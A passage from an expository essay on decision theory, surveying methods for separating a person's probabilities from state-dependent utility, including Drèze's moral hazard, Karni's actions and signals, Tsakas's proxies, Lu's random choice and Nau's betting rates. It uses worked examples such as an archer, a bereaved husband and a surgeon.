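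*A Theory of Stochastic Choice under Uncertainty* (Karni and Safra, 2016) applies the method to a person's own future moods, which are even further from anyone's control and each have their own tastes and beliefs. Her choices between menus reveal something about the moods she expects, for example when she pays to keep an option open. But a dish she would enjoy greatly in a rare mood may add as much to a menu as one she would enjoy slightly in a common mood, so these choices alone do not determine the probabilities of the moods. Karni and Safra therefore also ask her to rank experiences across moods, such as hearing Beethoven's Ninth Symphony in a good mood and Mozart's Requiem when depressed. They acknowledge that, because people do not generally choose their moods, such preferences "are hypothetical and can only be expressed verbally".

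### What money is worth in sickness

Economists who study insurance have to measure how the value of money changes with health, because the right amount of cover depends on it. If a dollar is worth less to someone when she is ill, she should buy less cover than she would if its value stayed the same. None of their methods relies on choices alone, and each makes a different assumption to supply what choices don't reveal.

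*What Good Is Wealth Without Health?* (Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo, 2013) uses people's reports of their own well-being as a stand-in for utility. The data come from the Health and Retirement Study, which follows older Americans over many years, and include each person's health, permanent income and answers to questions about well-being. Richer people tend to report greater well-being than poorer people, and if this gap narrows as people become ill, extra money must be adding less to their utility. If the gap were ten points among healthy people and eight among the sick, for example, an extra dollar would be worth about a fifth less to the sick.

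Finkelstein and colleagues estimated that when the number of chronic diseases rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ, the value of additional consumption falls by 10 to 25 per cent relative to its value for someone with no chronic disease. Across a wide range of specifications, they could reject the hypothesis that health makes no difference. An earlier version of the study gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 17 per cent for the fall. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size. Their illustrative calculations suggest that an effect this large can substantially change the best level of health insurance and of lifetime saving.

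We can use these figures to see how far an observer would misjudge someone's beliefs from her bets on health. Suppose she thinks she has an even chance of falling ill, and a dollar would be worth 10 per cent less to her if she did. By the formula for the four husbands, an observer who ignored this difference would infer that she gives herself a 0.53 chance of staying well. If a dollar would be worth 25 per cent less, the observer would infer 0.57. These errors are much smaller than the one in the downhearted husband's case, and an observer who only wanted a rough idea of her beliefs might accept them.

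But the estimate assumes that a point on the well-being scale represents the same amount of utility for the sick as for the healthy. If illness made people report smaller differences for the same change in well-being, the gap in reported well-being between rich and poor would narrow among the sick even if money was worth as much to them as before. This is the same scale factor problem that arises with bets.

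In *Utility Functions That Depend on Health Status* (1990), W. Kip Viscusi and William Evans surveyed workers at chemical plants, asking them to imagine working with a different and possibly more hazardous chemical. The workers said how dangerous they thought the job would be and how much more pay they would want. Viscusi and Evans concluded that a dollar is worth less to an injured worker than to a healthy one. Their method avoids questions about well-being, but it relies on workers' own reports of their beliefs about risk and the pay they would accept.

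More recent surveys come closer to asking Karni and Schmeidler's question. Jeffrey Brown, Gopi Shah Goda and Kathleen McGarry asked an American survey panel hypothetical questions about the value of money in good and poor health, and found that the answers varied considerably. John Ameriks and his co-authors, in *Long-Term-Care Utility and Late-in-Life Saving* (2020), asked older clients of the investment company Vanguard to make hypothetical financial decisions, including some about money for a time when they might need help with everyday activities such as dressing and eating. Combining the answers with data on wealth, they estimated that the wish to have enough money for such care explains a substantial part of older Americans' savings.

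That is the opposite of the findings on chronic disease. Both results can be true, since someone with a bad heart may get less from travel and restaurants, while someone who cannot dress herself may badly want money for good care. An estimate of how illness in general changes the value of money would hide this difference.

If such a survey states the chance of needing care and asks people to divide money between the case where they need care and the case where they don't, it follows the 1983 version of the method and has the same weakness. A respondent who thinks she is healthier than most people may assume her own chance is lower than the stated one and set aside little for care. The economist will then conclude that money would mean less to her when she needed help.

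## Using choices that change or track the odds

The husband can't choose whether his wife lives, but people influence many of the events they bet on. For example, an archer can miss on purpose, and a bet may give her a reason to. Her responses to different bets can reveal how likely she thinks she is to hit the target and how much she would value money if she did.

### The archer's bets

Suppose an archer hits the target with probability 0.8 when she tries, and can miss whenever she wants. After a hit she advances to the next round and will need money for travel, so a dollar is worth one unit of utility to her after a hit and half a unit after a miss. For now, assume she cares only about money. The observer offers her bets on the shot without knowing any of this, and cannot see where she aims.

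- If a bet pays mainly for a hit, she tries to hit. Adding $10 for a miss is then worth 0.2 × 10 × ½ = 1 unit to her, as much as adding $1.25 to the prize for a hit.
- If a bet pays mainly for a miss, she misses on purpose. Adding $10 for a miss is then worth 10 × ½ = 5 units, as much as adding $6.25 to the prize for a hit in a bet that she is trying to win with a hit.

So money for a miss counts five times as much in bets on a miss as in bets on a hit. A dollar after a miss is worth the same to her in both kinds of bet, so a miss must be five times as likely when she is betting on one. When she bets on a miss, she doesn't care whether a hit would earn her a few dollars, although she does in other bets, so she must be certain to miss. The observer concludes that she misses one time in five when she tries to hit. In bets on a hit, a dollar for a miss counts one eighth as much as a dollar for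 a hit. A miss is a quarter as likely as a hit in those bets, so a dollar must be worth half as much to her after a miss as after a hit.

A spectator with the same opinion of the archer and the same values would weigh the two prizes one to eight in every bet, so those bets would not be enough to work out the probability of a hit.

The archer's choices can also reveal a level constant, which never affected the husband's bets. Suppose a hit pays $100, and a dollar is worth twice as much to her after a hit as after a miss. If she cares only about money, she will start missing on purpose when the prize for a miss rises above $200. If she also takes pride in a hit, and that pride is worth as much to her as an extra $50 after a hit, she will keep trying to hit until the prize for a miss reaches $300. The observer can see the switch because she suddenly gives more weight to extra money for a miss.

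Economists call this kind of situation moral hazard, a term they also use when a homeowner with generous fire insurance becomes careless with matches. Drèze began building a theory of belief on it in 1961. Karni (2008) explains in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that Drèze used Anscombe and Aumann's framework but dropped their assumption that it doesn't matter whether a lottery takes place before or after the agent learns the state.

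The archer shows why he dropped it. Suppose a coin toss determines whether she gets $100 for a hit or $100 for a miss. If she sees the coin before she shoots, she can aim accordingly, and the gamble is worth ½ × 80 + ½ × 50 = 65 units. If she sees it afterwards, her best option is to try to hit, which is worth ½ × 80 + ½ × 10 = 45 units. Someone with no influence over the shot would not care when the toss took place, so an observer can infer from her preference for an early toss that she thinks she can affect the result.

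### How much influence is enough

In Drèze's model, the agent can bring about any of several probability functions and chooses the best one for each act. If *P* is the set of these functions, the value of an act is

*V*(*f*) = the largest value, over all *p* in *P*, of *p*(*s*₁)·*u*₁(*f*(*s*₁)) + … + *p*(*s*ₙ)·*u*ₙ(*f*(*s*ₙ))

Baccelli's *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (2019) shows that one can state this model in Savage's framework, without known odds. An agent in this model typically violates the sure-thing principle, because the prize in one state can affect whether she tries to bring about another.

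A rival description of the agent multiplies the probability of each state *s* by some number *r*(*s*) and divides the utility of every outcome in that state by the same number. The new probabilities must still add up to 1:

*p*(*s*₁)·*r*(*s*₁) + … + *p*(*s*ₙ)·*r*(*s*ₙ) = 1

An ordinary bettor has one probability function, so the observer has one equation for *n* unknowns, and many rivals satisfy it. An agent who can influence the state has several probability functions, and the same numbers *r* must satisfy the equation for each of them. Baccelli proves that no rival is possible if these functions, written as lists of numbers (vectors), include as many linearly independent ones as there are states. Vectors are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

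He gives two sets of three vectors for a problem with three states. We can think of each vector as a different way for an archer to shoot at a target with a gold centre and an outer ring.

| Set | Way of shooting | Gold | Miss | Outer ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Careless | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Succeeds | Aiming for gold | 5/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Succeeds | Playing safe | 3/10 | 1/10 | 3/5 |
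| Fails | Careless | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Fails | More careless | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Fails | Most careless | 1/12 | 2/3 | 1/4 |

The vectors in the successful set are linearly independent, so the only solution is *r* = 1 for every state, which is the original description. In the other set, the outer ring is always three times as likely as the gold. The archer can change her chance of hitting the target but not the relative chances of landing in each part of it. The probabilities for her "more careless" shot are also exactly halfway between those for the other two, so it adds no new equation.

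Baccelli gives a rival description of the unsuccessful set, in which the gold and the outer ring are always equally likely. The vectors become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). This doubles the probability of the gold and cuts that of the ring by a third, so the rival halves the utility of every prize for the gold and multiplies that of every prize for the ring by 3/2. The observer cannot use any bet to tell the two descriptions apart, but can still work out the chance of a miss, which is the same in both.

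Drèze and Aldo Rustichini wrote that choices identify an agent's beliefs exactly when she thinks she can influence the probability of every state. Baccelli points out that this influence is not enough. In the unsuccessful set, the archer influences all three probabilities but can't influence the gold and the ring separately. An agent facing ten states would need ten independent ways to influence them.

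### What the observer must assume about influence

The argument also assumes that the worth of an outcome in a state does not depend on the act. Suppose the archer is ashamed of cheating, so that money she wins by missing on purpose is worth only half as much to her as money she wins after an honest miss. Money for a miss will then count only two and a half times as much when she misses on purpose as when she tries to hit, instead of five times. The observer will conclude that she misses 40 per cent of the time when she tries, instead of 20. Baccelli notes that decision theorists usually leave this assumption unstated. Without it, one could rescale probabilities and utilities separately for each act, and the original problem would return. He thinks that utilities that vary with both the act and the state have no clear interpretation, but they seem to have one in the case of the ashamed archer.

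Drèze's model also assumes that the agent's different ways of influencing the state take the same effort. If trying to hit the target tired the archer, the observer could mistake her dislike of effort for a lack of pride.

Baccelli's other objection is that the method reveals beliefs that depend on the agent's own actions. He imagines a manager betting on whether her employee will be promoted when the promotion is her own decision. Her opinion about the promotion cannot be separated from her opinion about what she will do. He concludes that the method replaces one identification problem with another, since observers usually want beliefs they can use in their own decisions. The objection is strong in the manager's case but weaker in the archer's, because it is useful to know the archer's chance of hitting the target when she tries.

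The method is least useful where we most need it. People cannot influence the weather. The surgeon can influence his wife's operation, but he will do his best whatever he has bet, so the observer will see only one probability vector and will still infer from his bets that she has a two-thirds chance of surviving.

### Actions and signals the observer can see

Drèze's observer sees only the agent's bets, but in Karni's theory, published in 2011, the observer also sees what information the agent receives and what he then does to influence the state. In Karni's main example, a man has a blood test for cholesterol and then decides whether to diet and exercise and what insurance to buy. The test result is a signal, diet and exercise are actions, his later state of health is what Karni calls an "effect", and the insurance is a bet on that effect. The agent ranks plans that specify an action and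 a bet for each possible signal.

Under Karni's axioms, the value of a plan is the sum over all signals *x* of

*μ*(*x*) · [*π*(*s*₁ | *x*, *a*)·*u*₁(*b*(*s*₁)) + … + *π*(*s*ₙ | *x*, *a*)·*u*ₙ(*b*(*s*ₙ)) + *v*(*a*)]

Here *μ*(*x*) is the probability of signal *x*, *a* and *b* are the action and bet planned for that signal, *π*(*s* | *x*, *a*) is the probability of state *s* given the signal and the action, and *v*(*a*) is the direct value of the action, such as the unpleasantness of exercise.

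The theory derives a constant outcome from choices instead of assuming one. Karni defines a constant-utility bet as one whose payments exactly offset the state's effect on the agent. Suppose *m* dollars give the man a utility of *m* if he stays healthy and *m*/2 − 20 if he falls ill. Exercise lowers his utility by 5. It also lowers his chance of illness from 0.6 to 0.3 after a bad test result and from 0.1 to 0.05 after a good one.

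| Bet | Net gain from exercise after a bad result | Net gain after a good result |
|---|---|---|
| No payments | 0.3 × 20 − 5 = 1 | 0.05 × 20 − 5 = −4 |
| $10 if healthy, $60 if ill | −5 | −5 |
| Nothing if healthy, $100 if ill | −0.3 × 30 − 5 = −14 | −0.05 × 30 − 5 = −6.5 |

With the middle bet he has 10 units of utility whether he is healthy or ill, so exercise brings him only effort, and he dislikes it equally whatever the test showed. With either of the other bets, how much he dislikes it depends on the result, because the result affects how much exercise changes his chances. The observer can therefore recognise a constant-utility bet as one under which the test result changes neither how he ranks actions nor how strongly he prefers one to another. She measures the strength of a preference by how much she would have to change his plans for other results to make up for his taking the action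 he likes less.

Other constant-utility bets for this man are $20 if healthy and $80 if ill, and nothing if healthy and $40 if ill. Each extra $10 in health needs an extra $20 in illness to match it, so money is worth half as much to him when he is ill. The $40 therefore adds 20 units of utility when he is ill, and this only brings him level with being healthy and receiving nothing, so illness itself lowers his utility by 20 units. The observer now has both the scale factor and the level constant. Savage had to assume that a fixed payment is worth the same in every state, but Karni can test this by checking whether fixed payments are constant-utility bets.

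If two descriptions of an ordinary bettor's beliefs and values both fit his present choices, they also predict the same choices after he learns something new. Karni points out that this need not hold for an insurance customer who can influence his own risks. An insurer that describes such a customer's present choices correctly but attributes the wrong beliefs to him may mispredict his choices once he learns something new. It could then offer him a policy that he would accept but that would make him careless.

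The theory requires constant-utility bets, and Karni acknowledges that they may not exist. For example, no payment would make the devastated husband as well off without his wife as with her. At least one action must also change the agent's chances after some signal, or an observer can learn nothing from how he ranks actions. Finally, the observer must be able to see the actions. Baccelli notes that economists who study moral hazard usually assume that actions are hidden, since an insurer rarely knows whether its customers exercise.

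The observer must still assume that an action does not change what money is worth in a given state. One of Karni's axioms requires the man to compare sums of money in a given state the same way whether or not he exercises. But doubling the worth of every dollar would not change those comparisons, so a man who enjoyed money more after a year of exercise could still satisfy the axiom.

### Betting on the treatment instead of the recovery

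Someone who cannot influence an event may still have beliefs about something connected with it. Tsakas uses such beliefs to find out what the wife of the man with Guillain-Barré syndrome thinks of his chances. Her indifference about the insurance could not show this, so Tsakas adds a second uncertainty, which he calls a proxy. Once she knows her husband's health, the proxy does not affect what money is worth to her.

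In his main example, the husband takes part in a trial of a new drug. The doctors tell his wife that he has an equal chance of getting the drug or a placebo, but not which one he got. The husband doesn't know he is in a trial, so hope cannot affect his recovery. Suppose his wife believes he has a 0.1 chance of recovering on the placebo and 0.3 on the drug. She then holds these beliefs about the four possible combinations of treatment and outcome.

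| | He recovers | He stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

The observer knows only the two totals of 0.5 and recovers the rest in four steps.

1. She offers the wife bets on the treatment that pay out only if he recovers. These show that the wife gives the placebo a probability of 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 if he recovers.
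2. She offers similar bets that pay out only if he stays paralysed, which give 0.45/0.8 = 0.5625.
3. She looks for the overall chance of recovery *R* that makes these two answers average out to the announced 50 per cent. The equation *R* × 0.25 + (1 − *R*) × 0.5625 = 0.5 gives *R* = 0.2.
4. The chance that he had the placebo and recovers is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Dividing by 0.5 gives a 0.1 chance of recovery on the placebo.

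The wife thinks a placebo does nothing, so 0.1 is also the chance she would have given him if there had been no trial.

Bets on the treatment avoid the earlier problem because each one pays out in only one state of health. In the first step, the wife compares a dollar if he recovers and had the placebo with a chance *r* of a dollar if he recovers. If *g* is the worth of a dollar to her if he recovers, she is indifferent when

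0.2 × 0.25 × *g* = 0.2 × *r* × *g*

The worth of the dollar cancels, and so does the chance of recovery, which leaves *r* = 0.25.

But the chance of recovery cancels, so these bets alone can't determine it. The wife's two answers are consistent with any chance of recovery between 0 and 1, and each value implies a different chance that he had the placebo.

| Overall chance of recovery | Implied chance of placebo | Implied chance of recovery on placebo |
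|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

The announced 50 per cent identifies the second row. One of Tsakas's referees pointed out that it plays the same part as the known odds in Anscombe and Aumann's method. Tsakas's method therefore depends on the wife believing the announcement. Suppose she suspects that the doctors are saving the drug for other patients, and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that her husband has the placebo. Her beliefs about recovery are the same as before, but her answers will be 0.33 and 0.66. An observer who relies on the announced figure will conclude that she gives him a 0.325 chance of recovery on the placebo, more than three times what she believes.

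### What makes a good proxy

Tsakas sets out four conditions for a proxy, which in the drug trial are as follows:

- Once the wife knows her husband's state of health, she has no stake in which treatment he had.
- Some possible result for the proxy, here the placebo, leaves her belief about recovery as it was.
- Her probability for each treatment agrees with the announced one.
- Her beliefs about the treatment, given recovery and given paralysis, are linearly independent. With two states of health, this just means that they differ.

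Nobody can check the first three conditions from her choices. An observer who accepts the first can check the fourth. The fourth is the same mathematical condition that Baccelli needed for the archer, except that the vectors now list probabilities for the proxy, with one vector for each state. A problem with five states therefore needs a proxy with at least five possible values.

The first condition plays the same role as Savage's assumption about constant outcomes. It could fail if, for example, the drug had side effects that made extra money more useful. If the drug made money 10 per cent more useful, whatever the husband's health, the observer would infer a 0.06 chance of recovery on the placebo instead of 0.1. If it made money 50 per cent more useful, the wife's two answers would be 0.18 and 0.46. No mixture of these gives 0.5, so the observer would know that something was wrong. The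 error from 0.1 to 0.06 is small compared with the error the observer would have made by assuming that a dollar was worth the same to the wife in both states. The wife's indifference about the insurance would then have implied a 0.9 chance of recovery.

A proxy also needs a strong connection with the state. If the wife thought the drug raised her husband's chances only from 0.1 to 0.12, her answers would be about 0.45 and 0.51. From these rounded figures the observer would infer a 0.15 chance on the placebo instead of 0.1, and if she said 0.50 instead of 0.51, no chance at all. The questions are also hard, because the wife has to imagine that her husband has recovered and reason backwards to what he was probably given. Tsakas acknowledges that people make mistakes in this kind of reasoning.

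Tsakas's main reply to doubts about any one proxy is that there are many others. If the wife has worries about the drug, the observer could ask about a harmless gene that half of all men carry and that affects recovery. The observer can also make a proxy. She asks a group of experts, such as doctors, medical students or AI tools, whether the husband will recover. She puts a green ball in an urn for each "yes" and a red ball for each "no", then adds meaningless balls, half green and half red. She draws a ball, shows the wife its colour, and tells her what share of the balls of that colour stand for real predictions. The wife then bets on whether this ball stands for a real prediction, first supposing that her husband recovers and then supposing that he doesn't. The observer doesn't need to know how good the wife thinks the experts are, as long as the wife thinks their predictions carry some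 information.

This lets the method apply much more widely than Drèze's. It works for events that nobody can influence and, as Tsakas points out, for facts that are already settled. He suggests using it on supporters of rival candidates in an election, who tend to predict that their own side will win. Psychologists usually attribute this to wishful thinking, but some of these voters may plan to emigrate if they lose, and money may be worth less to them abroad. Their bets could then make them look more optimistic than they are.

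Once the observer knows the wife's probabilities, her ordinary choices determine the scale factors. If she gives her husband a 0.1 chance of recovery and is indifferent about the insurance, then 10,000 × 0.1 × *g*₁ = 90,000 × 0.9 × *g*₂, so a dollar must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't. Few people value money that way, so an observer who found such a figure should probably doubt one of the assumptions before accepting it.

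In *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022), an earlier version of the work, Tsakas claims that the result also shows which state the wife would rather be in. This does not follow, because if her husband needed expensive care, a dollar might be worth more to her while he was paralysed even though she wanted him to recover. The theorem in the published version leaves the level constants free, although Tsakas still describes the scale factor as the "utility from the state".

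### Repeated decisions

In 2019 the economist Jay Lu proposed a method for people who make the same kind of decision many times, such as doctors, loan officers and recruiters. Tsakas considers it close to his own. Both methods work out the probabilities of the states from the probability of a signal given each state and the overall probability of the signal. Tsakas obtains the conditional probabilities from bets and the overall probability from an announcement, while Lu obtains the overall probability from how often the agent makes each choice.

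Suppose a loan officer sees a credit check that the observer doesn't see, and approves a loan only when the check is clean. The observer knows that checks are clean for 90 per cent of borrowers who will repay and for 40 per cent of those who won't. If the officer approves 80 per cent of applications, the probability *R* that a borrower will repay must satisfy

0.9 × *R* + 0.4 × (1 − *R*) = 0.8

so *R* is 0.8. The observer did not need to know how much the officer minds a bad loan compared with a lost customer. If he doesn't know how accurate the checks are, Lu's method can infer this from choices under two signals, one more informative than the other.

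Evidence alone does not separate rival descriptions, so the method relies on how often the evidence turns up. In this simple example, the observer treats the frequency of clean checks as the officer's own probability of seeing one. If she is too pessimistic about borrowers but still approves everyone with a clean check, the observer will measure the actual repayment rate and mistake it for her belief. The method also needs many independent decisions, so, as Tsakas notes, we cannot use it to learn what the wife thinks about a single recovery.

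### Very large stakes

In 1999, Karni proposed a method that uses very large bets, and he published a similar one with Jean-Yves Jaffray the same year. According to Tsakas, both methods assume that the utility of money in each state has a limit, and they approximate the agent's beliefs more closely as the stakes grow.

Suppose the husband gives his wife an even chance of surviving, and that *m* dollars are worth *m*/(*m* + 100) to him if she lives and *m*/(*m* + 300) if she dies. A prize of $100 is worth 0.5 if she lives and 0.25 if she dies, so an observer who ignored the difference would infer that he gives her a two-thirds chance of survival. A prize of $10,000 is worth 0.990 and 0.971, so the observer would infer a chance of 0.505. As the prize grows, both utilities approach 1, and the inferred chance approaches the one-half he actually believes.

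But this works only because the two utilities have the same limit. If the husband's utility as a widower could never rise above ½, larger prizes would take the observer back towards two thirds. A limit in every state is therefore not enough, and no bet can show that the limits are equal. Observers would also have to pay out enormous sums or use hypothetical ones, as Karni recognised.

Jaffray and Karni also considered people whose circumstances differ between states only because they have money at stake that the observer cannot see. For example, a financial analyst might own shares in a company whose prospects she is assessing. Jaffray and Karni first find out how much she already stands to gain or lose in each state, and then measure her beliefs in the usual way. This method would not help with the husband, because his grief is not a financial stake.

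### Agents who do not maximise expected utility

The archer's probabilities vary with the bet because she can change the odds. Other people's vary with the bet because they are unsure which probabilities to use. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a theory for such people, maxmin expected utility, in which a person has a set of probability functions and judges each act by the one that gives it the lowest expected utility. Baccelli shows that the argument about linearly independent vectors applies to this person too, even though she can't change the odds.

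Suppose one colleague tells the husband that his wife has a one-quarter chance of surviving, and another tells him three quarters. Suppose also that a dollar is worth half as much to him if she dies. Leave aside for now how much he values her life, so only the money counts.

- If a bet leaves him better off when she lives, he uses the lower chance of survival. A dollar if she lives has a weight of ¼, and a dollar if she dies has a weight of ¾ × ½ = ⅜.
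- If a bet leaves him better off when she dies, he uses the higher chance. A dollar if she lives has a weight of ¾, and a dollar if she dies has a weight of ¼ × ½ = ⅛.

When he switches from a bet on survival to a bet on death, the weight of money if she lives triples and its weight if she dies falls to a third. The worth of money in each state hasn't changed, so the probabilities must have changed in the same proportions. If *p* is the lower chance of survival, the new probabilities are 3*p* and (1 − *p*)/3. They must sum to 1, so *p* = ¼. The observer can therefore work out that his two probabilities of survival are ¼ and ¾, and that a dollar is worth half as much to him after her death.

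If he values his wife's life more than any prize, however, he is better off if she lives, whatever he bets. He will then always use the lower chance of her death, and the observer will see only one set of weights. So the method faces the same obstacle as Drèze's in the husband's case, because nothing the observer can offer would make him hope she dies.

Baccelli extends the argument to most other alternatives to expected utility, including Choquet expected utility, in which a state's weight depends on how its outcome ranks among the act's possible outcomes. All of them need enough linearly independent vectors and the assumption that an outcome's worth in a state does not vary with the act. He doesn't regard this as good news for economists who want to infer beliefs from choices. An observer can sometimes identify the probabilities of someone who violates the sure-thing principle, but not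 those of someone who satisfies all of Savage's axioms. It is also unclear whether the identified probabilities are beliefs. The husband's range from one quarter to three quarters might reflect what he thinks, or how cautious he is about acting on it.

Tsakas reports that Chew and Wang (2020) and Lasse Mononen (2023) also studied cases outside expected utility in which the problem disappears, while Karni (2020) found cases in which it remains. Baccelli's argument would lead us to expect this mixed result, because if a theory applies the same probabilities to every act, an observer can rescale them just as before.

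### Comparing the methods

Each method replaces Savage's assumption about constant outcomes with another that choices cannot confirm. Tsakas compares this to the use of instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers measure the effect of one thing on another by finding a third that influences the first and affects the second only through it. They still make an assumption they cannot test, but they can choose one that is easier to believe. The table includes the hypothetical rankings from the previous section for comparison.

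| Method | Data it needs | Untestable assumption | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical rankings (Karni and Schmeidler) | Bets, and a ranking of lotteries over states and outcomes | The reported ranking reflects the values that guide the agent's bets | Scale factors and level constants |
| Unseen influence (Drèze) | Bets on events that the agent can affect in enough independent ways | The worth of an outcome in a state does not depend on how the agent brought the state about, and influence costs no extra effort | Scale factors and level constants |
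| Actions and signals (Karni) | Plans that assign visible actions and bets to each signal | Actions and signals do not change what an outcome is worth in a state | Scale factors and level constants, if constant-utility bets exist |
| Proxy (Tsakas) | Bets on the proxy in each state, its announced odds, and ordinary bets | The agent has no stake in the proxy once she knows the state, believes the announced odds, and learns nothing about the state from one of the proxy's results | Scale factors |
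| Random choice (Lu) | Many similar decisions, each with a new signal | The agent's probabilities for the signals match how often they occur | Scale factors |
| Large stakes (Karni; Jaffray and Karni) | Enormous or hypothetical bets | The utility of money has the same limit in every state | Scale factors |
| Maxmin expected utility (Baccelli) | Bets by an agent who uses enough independent probability vectors | The worth of an outcome in a state does not depend on the act | Scale factors, and level constants if the bets can change which state the agent fears |

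## Whether a fact is missing or only a convention

Some theorists think we don't need any of the methods for separating probabilities from scale factors, because once we know how a person ranks acts there is nothing more to discover. Others think the husband really gives his wife an even chance, and an observer who writes down two thirds is wrong.

### State-independence as a choice of scale

Defenders of Savage's method can argue that state-independent utility is a normalisation, like setting zero degrees at the freezing point of water, which no measurement could show to be wrong. All the rival pairs predict the same choices among acts, even after the person learns something new, so no bet could show that the husband's odds are not 2 to 1. Baccelli accepts that the convention is good enough for predicting what one person will do. Grant and Karni (2002), in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs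 and Valuations be Correctly Represented?*, also say that "nothing essential is lost" by adopting it if we study only individual decisions.

Baccelli doesn't think we should keep the convention just because it gives the simplest description. He says simplicity is a good reason to keep an assumption that a theory needs but that fits the data imperfectly. No data could count against this assumption, and economists who study insurance manage without it. He calls it "a metaphysical commitment of sorts".

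The convention also works less well for people who cannot rank every pair of acts. Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* uses an example by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane that we can apply to a couple who choose one act over another only when both prefer it. With two states and three outcomes, both partners give the best outcome utility 1 and the worst utility 0 in either state. She gives the first state probability 0.1 and the middle outcome utility 0.1, while he gives them 0.3 and 0.4.

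Any weighted average of the two partners' expected utilities also fits the couple's joint choices. But in an equal average, the middle outcome has utility 0.325 in the first state and 0.231 in the second, although each partner values it equally in both states. Nau proves that when preferences are incomplete, Anscombe and Aumann's axioms guarantee only that at least one fitting description has a state-independent utility. An observer who insists on state-independent utility as a convention must therefore discard other descriptions that fit just as well.

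### Betting rates instead of beliefs

De Finetti began his treatise on probability with the claim "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST". He meant that probability is not an objective feature of the world and exists only in people's minds. Nau (2001), in *De Finetti was Right*, goes further and argues that no number measures a person's pure belief, free of his attitude to money. What does exist, on this view, is his betting rate for money, also known as his risk-neutral probability. If *m*(*s*) is the worth of an extra dollar to him in state *s*, his betting rate for that state is

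*p*(*s*)·*m*(*s*) / [*p*(*s*₁)·*m*(*s*₁) + … + *p*(*s*ₙ)·*m*(*s*ₙ)]

A farmer thinks a drought is as likely as not. He earns $100,000 in a wet year and $50,000 in a dry one, and an extra dollar is worth twice as much to him when he has half the income. He will pay up to 67 cents for a small ticket that pays a dollar in a drought. An insurer who wants to sell him cover needs to know that price, but not whether he would pay it because he thinks a drought is likely or because he would need the money more in one.

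Nau argues in a later paper that a person can also learn from evidence by updating betting rates with Bayes' rule, provided that, given whether the hypothesis is true, the person has no stake in the experiment's result and no influence over it. A statistician can then update without finding a "true" prior.

The weakness of betting rates is that they can also change when no evidence arrives. If the farmer bought enough insurance to have the same income in both years, his rate for a drought would fall from 67 to 50 cents, although he had learned nothing about the weather. This would matter to a neighbour who used the rate to decide whether to plant a crop that needs rain, though not to the insurer.

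Nau also wrote that true probability makes sense only as a primitive "revealed by unsubstantiated verbal reports". Baccelli reads this as advice to rely on such reports. It seems more likely that Nau meant this as an objection to true probabilities, since the rest of his argument is that we can do without them.

### Belief as a starting point

Some statisticians were willing to start from judgements of likelihood. Bernard Koopman did so in 1940 and I. J. Good in 1950. In 1970 Morris DeGroot gave a version in which a person ranks events by the relation "at least as likely as", and the ranking satisfies five axioms:

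- Of any two events, the person thinks one more likely or both equally likely.
- Suppose that *A*₁ and *A*₂ cannot both happen, and that *B*₁ and *B*₂ cannot both happen. If *B*₁ is at least as likely as *A*₁, and *B*₂ as *A*₂, then "*B*₁ or *B*₂" is at least as likely as "*A*₁ or *A*₂". If either comparison is strict, so is the result.
- Every event is at least as likely as an impossible one, and a certain event is more likely than an impossible one.
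- If each event in a shrinking sequence is at least as likely as *B*, then so is the event that they all share.
- The person can compare events with an ideal spinner, whose pointer is equally likely to stop in any two arcs of the same length.

Exactly one probability function agrees with such a ranking. To find the husband's probability, the observer looks for an arc where he thinks the pointer is as likely to stop as his wife is to live. If the arc is half the circle, the probability is one half. Anscombe and Aumann's observer also uses a device with known odds, but she attaches a prize to it. DeGroot's method has no prizes, so the value of a prize to a widower cannot affect the result.

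The method also works for the surgeon who would care about nothing if his wife died, a case in which Karni and Schmeidler's hypothetical rankings failed, because he can still say that her death is as likely as the pointer stopping in a given half of the circle.

DeGroot's method gives up the economists' reason for using bets, because the surgeon loses nothing by saying what he hopes, or what would comfort his wife, instead of what he believes. Like Savage's agent, he must also be willing to make very fine comparisons, but his comparisons don't lead to choices that an observer could check.

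### The surgeon's advice

Suppose the surgeon's wife values a full recovery at 100, death at 0, and life without the operation at 60, so she will have the operation only if it is at least 60 per cent likely to succeed. She has no opinion about the odds and will adopt her husband's. A decision theorist tells her that his bets imply a two-thirds chance of success, which makes the operation worth about 67 to her, so she agrees to it. But her husband thinks the chance is one half. Had she known this, she would have valued the operation at only 50 and refused it.

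Someone who regards state-independence as a convention must say that both descriptions of the husband are equally good, yet they lead his wife to opposite decisions. She wants to combine his probability with her own values, so she doesn't need his utility, which measures what money is worth to him.

A follower of Nau could reply that she should treat her husband's bets as evidence and correct them for grief. That is good advice, but to follow it she must know how much less money would mean to him as a widower, and she cannot learn that scale factor from his bets.

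The comparison with temperature also fails in this case, because one forecast can be more accurate than another, whereas Celsius and Fahrenheit are equally accurate. If the surgeon has performed the operation hundreds of times and half his patients have lived, a forecast of one half fits his record and a forecast of two thirds does not.

Another reason to want the right pair of probabilities and utilities, which Karni gave in 1996, is that it makes what people say consistent with how they choose. The husband may tell his wife that her chances are even and then bet as though they were 2 to 1. On the conventional description he is lying or confused, but if we allow for how her death would affect him, he is being sincere.

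### A contract that backfires

Grant and Karni show that using the wrong pair of probabilities and utilities can also cost money. In their example, a producer hires an agent to advertise a concert. Demand may be high, moderate or low, bringing in $200, $100 or $30. Both think the three levels are equally likely with a narrow campaign. A wide campaign rules out low demand and leaves the other two equally likely. The effort lowers the agent's utility by 1 unit for the narrow campaign and 3 for the wide one. The producer cannot see which campaign he runs, so she must pay him in a way that makes him choose the one she wants.

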